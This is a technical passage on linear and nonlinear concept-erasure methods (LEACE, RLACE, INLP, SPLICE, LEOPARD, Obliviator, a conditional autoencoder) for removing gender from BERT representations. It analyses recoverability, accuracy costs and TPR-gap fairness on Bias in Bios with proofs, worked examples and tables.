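The theorem of Holstege and colleagues, that unregularised refitting gives the same predictions after any two projections that remove the same directions, explains why refitting has such an influence on comparisons. The main step of the proof is short. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two projections that send the same set of directions to zero. Applying $Q$ to a vector $x$ changes it only by something that $Q$ removes, so $x - Qx$ lies in that set. $P$ removes it too, which gives $P(x - Qx) = 0$, or

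$$Px = PQx$$

Suppose now that a classifier has weights $w$ and works on the vectors $Px$. Its scores are

$$w \cdot Px = w \cdot PQx = (P^\top w) \cdot Qx$$

A classifier with weights $P^\top w$ therefore gives the same scores on the vectors $Qx$. The reverse also holds, so classifiers trained on either set of vectors can make the same predictions. If training minimises the same loss over those predictions, it gives the same result for both sets. If one method shifts all vectors by a constant, as LEACE does, the classifier's constant term compensates for the shift.

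SAL and mean projection should therefore match LEACE's refitted scores of 78.1% and 0.158 on the same vectors, apart from any effect of regularisation.

The theorem also implies that if rank-1 RLACE achieves exact linear guardedness, it must remove the same direction as LEACE. A projection can equalise the two means only by removing the direction in which they differ, and a rank-1 projection removes only one direction. The probe's 52.48% suggests that RLACE came close to exact guardedness. If both methods are trained on identical vectors, the refitted profession classifiers should therefore be almost the same.

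The published reductions in the gap, 25% for RLACE and 20% for refitted LEACE, are compatible with this. The accuracy losses, 0.3 and 1.2 points, agree less well. PCA, regularisation or an imperfect RLACE solution could each explain the discrepancy, and neither paper includes an experiment that would distinguish between these causes.

The theorem does not cover INLP with 100 or 300 directions because INLP removes a larger subspace. If that subspace includes the direction that LEACE removes, every linear classifier available after INLP is also available after LEACE, but not the reverse, so refitting after INLP cannot achieve a lower training loss than refitting after LEACE. No choice of new weights could therefore have avoided the 7.2-point loss for INLP in the RLACE paper, at least on the training data.

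### SPLICE and the position of the remaining vectors

SPLICE (SPLINCE in the published version of the paper) makes the smallest change among the edits that erase gender linearly and keep the covariance with profession. In the two-feature example from the previous section, any such edit has to replace $x_1$ with a multiple of $x_2$. Suppose there are two professions, coded 1 and −1, and this code has covariance 0.6 with $x_1$ and 0.4 with $x_2$. All three edits below keep the second feature's covariance at 0.4. To keep the first feature's covariance at 0.6, SPLICE must replace $x_1$ with $1.5x_2$, because 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

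| Edit | $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes | Covariance with profession | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection or SAL | $(0,\; x_2)$ | (0, 0.4) | 1 |
| LEACE | $(0.5x_2,\; x_2)$ | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.75 |
| SPLICE | $(1.5x_2,\; x_2)$ | (0.6, 0.4) | 1.75 |

SPLICE moves the vectors more than twice as far as LEACE by this measure. A frozen classifier with weights (2, 1) gives a biography at (2, 1) a score of 5 before any edit, 1 after mean projection, 2 after LEACE, and 4 after SPLICE. None of the three edited scores is correct in itself, but they show how the choice of projection can change a frozen classifier's accuracy and TPR gap even when all three edits erase gender equally well.

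Regularised refitting lies between keeping the old classifier and refitting without a penalty. A common penalty is the sum of the squared weights, $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The smallest possible penalty for a classifier that produces the score $s x_2$ is $s^2$ after mean projection, $0.8s^2$ after LEACE and about $0.31s^2$ after SPLICE, so the penalty discourages the use of $x_2$ least after SPLICE. This difference shrinks as regularisation weakens and disappears without it.

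Keeping the covariance with profession becomes harder as its direction gets closer to that of the covariance with gender. If the covariance with profession were (0.6, 0.1), SPLICE would have to replace the first feature with $6x_2$, and the mean squared change would rise from 1.75 to 31. If it were (0.6, 0), no linear edit could erase gender and keep this covariance, because the two covariances would point in the same direction.

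This is a practical concern for Bias in Bios, where many professions are heavily skewed towards one gender. Holstege and colleagues studied the problem using the profession of professor, controlling how strongly that label correlated with gender. They report that SPLICE outperforms earlier projections on the dataset. Their theorem implies that any advantage over LEACE or SAL with a linear classifier must come from keeping the classifier frozen, regularising it or stopping its training early.

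## Is gender gone after linear erasure, and is the classifier fairer?

### Nonlinear probes still recover gender

The recoverability scores so far come from linear probes. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, applied LEACE to the [CLS] vectors of frozen BERT (the base uncased model) and then trained a nonlinear probe on the edited vectors. The probe identified gender correctly in 98.6% of the biographies, compared with 99.4% before erasure and 53.5% for always guessing the same gender. It was an ordinary small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) from the scikit-learn library, trained for at most 20 passes through the data.

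LEACE made gender somewhat harder to learn. Minimum description length, which measures how much effort a probe needs to predict a label, rose from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits. The strongest nonlinear erasures in the same experiments raised it to between 190 and 240 kilobits.

LEACE equalises the average vectors of women and men, but the two groups can still differ in other ways. Suppose a feature is 2 or −2 for women, equally often, and 1 or −1 for men, equally often. Both genders average 0, so a linear classifier trained with the usual loss learns nothing about gender from the feature. But its square is 4 for every woman and 1 for every man, and a neural network can learn to approximate this square. LEACE removes one of the 768 dimensions of BERT's vectors, and in the other 767 the groups can still differ in spread and in how the features vary together.

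The linear methods carry no guarantee against such probes. In the RLACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues found that nonlinear classifiers still predicted gender from word vectors with over 90% accuracy after erasure. They advised users to feed the edited vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a neural network. The 98.6% is therefore consistent with LEACE's theorem, but it matters to anyone who wants to share the edited vectors or put more than one layer on top of them, because a nonlinear classifier could then recover gender.

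### What nonlinear erasure costs

To prevent every possible probe from predicting gender, an edit must give women's and men's vectors the same distribution, not just the same average. Three recent methods are designed to do this.

**LEOPARD**, from Saillenfest and Lemberger, is still a projection, but it chooses its directions by comparing whole distributions. It minimises the maximum mean discrepancy:

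$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(f, f')] + \mathbb{E}[k(m, m')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(f, m)]$$

Here $f$ and $f'$ are the edited vectors of two random women, $m$ and $m'$ are those of two random men, and $k$ is a similarity score that falls from 1 towards 0 as two vectors move apart. The result is positive if vectors are more similar within a gender than across genders. With LEOPARD's Gaussian similarity score, it is zero only when the women's and men's vectors have the same distribution. LEOPARD uses no profession labels, and its best-performing version applies a LEACE projection first.

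**Obliviator**, which Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti present in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trains a small neural network to rewrite the vectors. Training makes the new vectors less dependent on gender while keeping them highly dependent on the original vectors. A second step selects combinations of features that carry other information but do not covary with gender, and the two steps repeat. One of the two versions also uses profession labels to decide what to keep.

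The **conditional autoencoder** in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham) compresses each vector to 512 numbers. A decoder network is trained to rebuild the original vector from those numbers and the person's gender label. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the 512 numbers do not need to contain it, and training penalizes statistical dependence between them and gender. This method uses no profession labels either.

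The table shows results on frozen BERT. The first six rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger. The last three come from Simai and colleagues and are approximate. All the LEOPARD rows include the initial LEACE step.

| Edit | Uses profession labels | Gender recoverability (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEACE | No | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| LEOPARD, 500 dimensions kept | No | 79.7 | 75.5 |
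| LEOPARD, 250 kept | No | 59.7 | 70.1 |
| LEOPARD, 150 kept | No | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD, 50 kept | No | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Obliviator | No | 56 | 56 |
| Obliviator | Yes | 56 | 61 |
| Conditional autoencoder | No | 56 | 74 |

LEACE lowers profession accuracy by almost nothing, but profession accuracy falls much more when a method brings a nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender down to about 56%. LEOPARD loses 14.5 points of profession accuracy at that level. If profession accuracy also started near 80% for the vectors behind the last three rows, the autoencoder loses about 6 points and Obliviator loses 19 to 24.

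The two papers used different probes, so the table does not show that LEOPARD beats Obliviator. Simai and colleagues used networks with five hidden layers, trained each gender probe three times and kept the highest accuracy. When they tested LEOPARD this way, its trade-off was worse than their own method's. They reported the best of five training runs for every method, so the last three rows are somewhat optimistic.

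A weak probe can make an erasure look complete when it isn't. Akbari and colleagues describe a simplified, single-step version of Obliviator that reduced their MLP probes to chance accuracy, although a nonlinear support vector machine still predicted the erased attribute with about 80% accuracy. When they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the MLPs, the MLPs did about as well as the support vector machine. The erasure had left the information in a form that the first MLPs failed to learn.

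Some gender information also seems to remain in LEOPARD's strictest setting, where the probe scores 54.1%. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared the shares of women and men whom a classifier assigned to each profession, and the absolute differences added up to 0.29 over the 28 professions. In a sample with equal numbers of women and men, someone who saw only the predicted professions could therefore guess gender correctly about 57% of the time (0.5 + 0.29/4). Plain accuracy on a test set with a male majority can miss a signal this weak.

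### Why some of the cost is unavoidable

Profession itself is evidence of gender, so an edit cannot remove all information about gender and keep everything about profession. For example, in an invented population with equal numbers of women and men, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. If the edited vectors are fully independent of gender, any classifier that uses them must call the same share of women and men nurses. If that share is 80%, the classifier could be right about every woman, but it would be wrong about at least 60% of the men, because only 20% of them are nurses. If the share is 20%, it could be right about every man but would be wrong about at least 60% of the women. Any share in between divides the errors between the two groups, and no share allows an overall accuracy above 70%.

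Simai and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, their autoencoder removes the concept and preserves everything else, but the proof assumes that everything else is independent of the concept. They acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible without this independence. In Bias in Bios, profession depends on gender, so the theorem does not guarantee the 74%, which is an experimental result.

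Some of the loss is avoidable, though. On vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder kept 76.3% profession accuracy, with gender recoverability at about 57%. On a small LLaMA model it kept about 81%, though with recoverability at 63%. The link between gender and profession in the biographies is the same for every model, so the size of the loss must also depend on how a model encodes the two and how well the erasure method separates them.

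### Erasing gender barely changes the gap in fine-tuned BERT

Making the profession classifier fairer is a separate goal from removing gender, and the RLACE paper directly tests whether erasure achieves it. Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict professions, removed gender from its [CLS] vectors, and retrained the final linear layer. The table gives means over five runs, with standard deviations for the two measures at issue.

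| Fine-tuned BERT | Gender recoverability (%) | Profession accuracy (%) | RMS TPR gap | Gap correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96.89 ± 1.01 | 85.12 | 0.123 ± 0.011 | 0.810 |
| RLACE, rank 1 | 54.59 ± 0.66 | 85.09 | 0.117 ± 0.011 | 0.794 |
| RLACE, rank 100 | 54.33 ± 0.36 | 85.04 | 0.115 ± 0.014 | 0.792 |
| INLP, rank 1 | 93.52 ± 1.42 | 85.12 | 0.122 ± 0.011 | 0.808 |
| INLP, rank 100 | 53.04 ± 0.97 | 84.98 | 0.113 ± 0.009 | 0.797 |
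| Adversarial training, linear adversary | 99.23 ± 0.09 | 84.92 | 0.124 ± 0.005 | 0.827 |
| Adversarial training, MLP adversary | 99.57 ± 0.05 | 84.87 | 0.128 ± 0.004 | 0.840 |

Rank-1 RLACE reduced a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 96.89% almost to the majority baseline of 53.52%, but the gap fell only from 0.123 to 0.117, about half a standard deviation. Even the largest drop in the table, 0.010 for rank-100 INLP, is smaller than one standard deviation of the unedited score. Each run fine-tuned its own copy of BERT, so much of that variation may come from differences between the copies. Comparing each copy before and after erasure might reveal a small but consistent improvement, but the paper reports no such comparison. In any case, rank-1 RLACE reduced the gap by only 5% here, compared with 25% on frozen BERT.

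Profession accuracy barely changed either, which suggests that the retrained classifier relied little on the direction that RLACE removed. Fine-tuning may have already given it better evidence of profession. If that evidence was less reliable for female surgeons than for male surgeons, for example, removing a separate gender direction would not have changed this.

The last two rows test adversarial training, a common alternative that changes BERT instead of editing its vectors afterwards. While BERT learns to predict professions, a second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict gender from the same vectors. Training also adjusts BERT to make the adversary less accurate. By the end, the adversary's accuracy was below 55%, which researchers commonly take as a sign of success. But new probes still recovered gender more than 99% of the time, more often than from BERT with ordinary fine-tuning.

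Adversarial training reduced neither the gap nor the recoverability of gender, so it is weak evidence about how recoverability relates to fairness. The RLACE rows are more informative because gender became almost unreadable to a linear probe while the gap stayed nearly the same. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the connection between the two measures is "not clear cut" and needs further study.

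### Equal averages do not mean equal true positive rates

Linear guardedness requires women and men to have the same average vector over all biographies, whereas the TPR gap compares them within one profession. The invented population of nurses and surgeons shows that guardedness can hold even when the TPR gap is large.

Suppose the representation has a single feature, which is 1 for female nurses and male surgeons and 0 for male nurses and female surgeons. Since 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons, the feature averages 0.8 for both genders. Now take a classifier that reads 1 as "nurse" and 0 as "surgeon":

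| Group | Share of its gender | Feature | Prediction | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 80% | 1 | Nurse | 1 |
| Male nurses | 20% | 0 | Surgeon | 0 |
| Female surgeons | 20% | 0 | Surgeon | 1 |
| Male surgeons | 80% | 1 | Nurse | 0 |

The classifier labels every woman correctly and every man incorrectly, so the TPR gap is 1 in both professions, the largest possible value, even though the representation is linearly guarded. A nonlinear probe would predict gender no better than a linear one. Because the feature has only two values and the same average for women and men, its whole distribution is also the same for both.

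This classifier is deliberately extreme, and with 50% accuracy it would be useless in practice. The same thing can happen in milder form in a realistic representation, as we can see by splitting the difference between the average vectors into two parts. Write $\mu_{F,y}$ and $\mu_{M,y}$ for the average vectors of women and men in profession $y$. Then

$$\mu_F - \mu_M = \sum_y P(y \mid F)\,(\mu_{F,y} - \mu_{M,y}) + \sum_y \big(P(y \mid F) - P(y \mid M)\big)\,\mu_{M,y}$$

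The first sum contains the differences between women and men in the same profession. The second arises because women and men work in different professions. LEACE makes the total zero, which only requires the two sums to cancel. In the invented case, the first sum is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and the second is 0.6 × 0 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.6. The differences within professions, which matter for the TPR gap, can therefore remain after LEACE.

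INLP's 2020 variant addresses the first sum directly, because it trains each gender classifier on people from a single profession. Among the invented nurses, the feature is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man, so the first classifier would find it and the projection would remove it. This may be one reason the gap fell so far in the 2020 experiments. But those experiments also removed up to 300 dimensions and did not include a version trained on all professions together, so the effect of training each classifier on a single profession is unknown.

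Equal averages within every profession would still not guarantee equal TPRs, because two groups with the same average can have different shares of people scoring above a cut-off.

Erasure can also change a probe's score without changing the profession classifier's predictions, if the probe predicts gender from a feature that the classifier doesn't use.

### Fairness after nonlinear erasure

Stronger erasure doesn't solve this problem, and complete independence from gender can conflict with a zero TPR gap. In the population of nurses and surgeons, suppose a classifier has equal TPRs for women and men in both professions. It then labels a share $a$ of the nurses and a share $b$ of the surgeons as nurses, regardless of gender. The share of all women it labels as nurses is $0.8a + 0.2b$, and the share of all men is $0.2a + 0.8b$. If its predictions are also independent of gender, these shares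 must be equal, which requires $a = b$. The classifier is then equally likely to label a surgeon or a nurse as a nurse, so its predictions carry no information about profession. With 28 professions the conflict is less strict, because a classifier with equal TPRs can still make different kinds of mistakes about women and men.

The gap did shrink in LEOPARD's results, but it did not keep shrinking as gender became harder to recover. With a nonlinear profession classifier, Saillenfest and Lemberger measured a gap of 0.156 on unedited vectors and 0.104 when LEOPARD kept 350 dimensions. Keeping only 250 lowered gender recoverability from 67.4% to 59.7% but left the gap at 0.106. The gap correlation fell much more, from 0.84 on the unedited vectors to 0.27 at 350 dimensions and 0.13 at 250. The many gaps that remained therefore had little to do with which gender dominated a profession.

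With 50 dimensions the gap fell to 0.082, but profession accuracy fell to 54.1%. A small gap means less when accuracy is low, because a classifier that calls everyone a professor has a TPR gap of zero in every profession. Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator reduced the gap from 0.157 to 0.046 on frozen BERT, the smallest gap reported for the biographies in any of these papers. They do not give the corresponding profession accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from recognising women and men more equally and how much from recognising fewer people overall.
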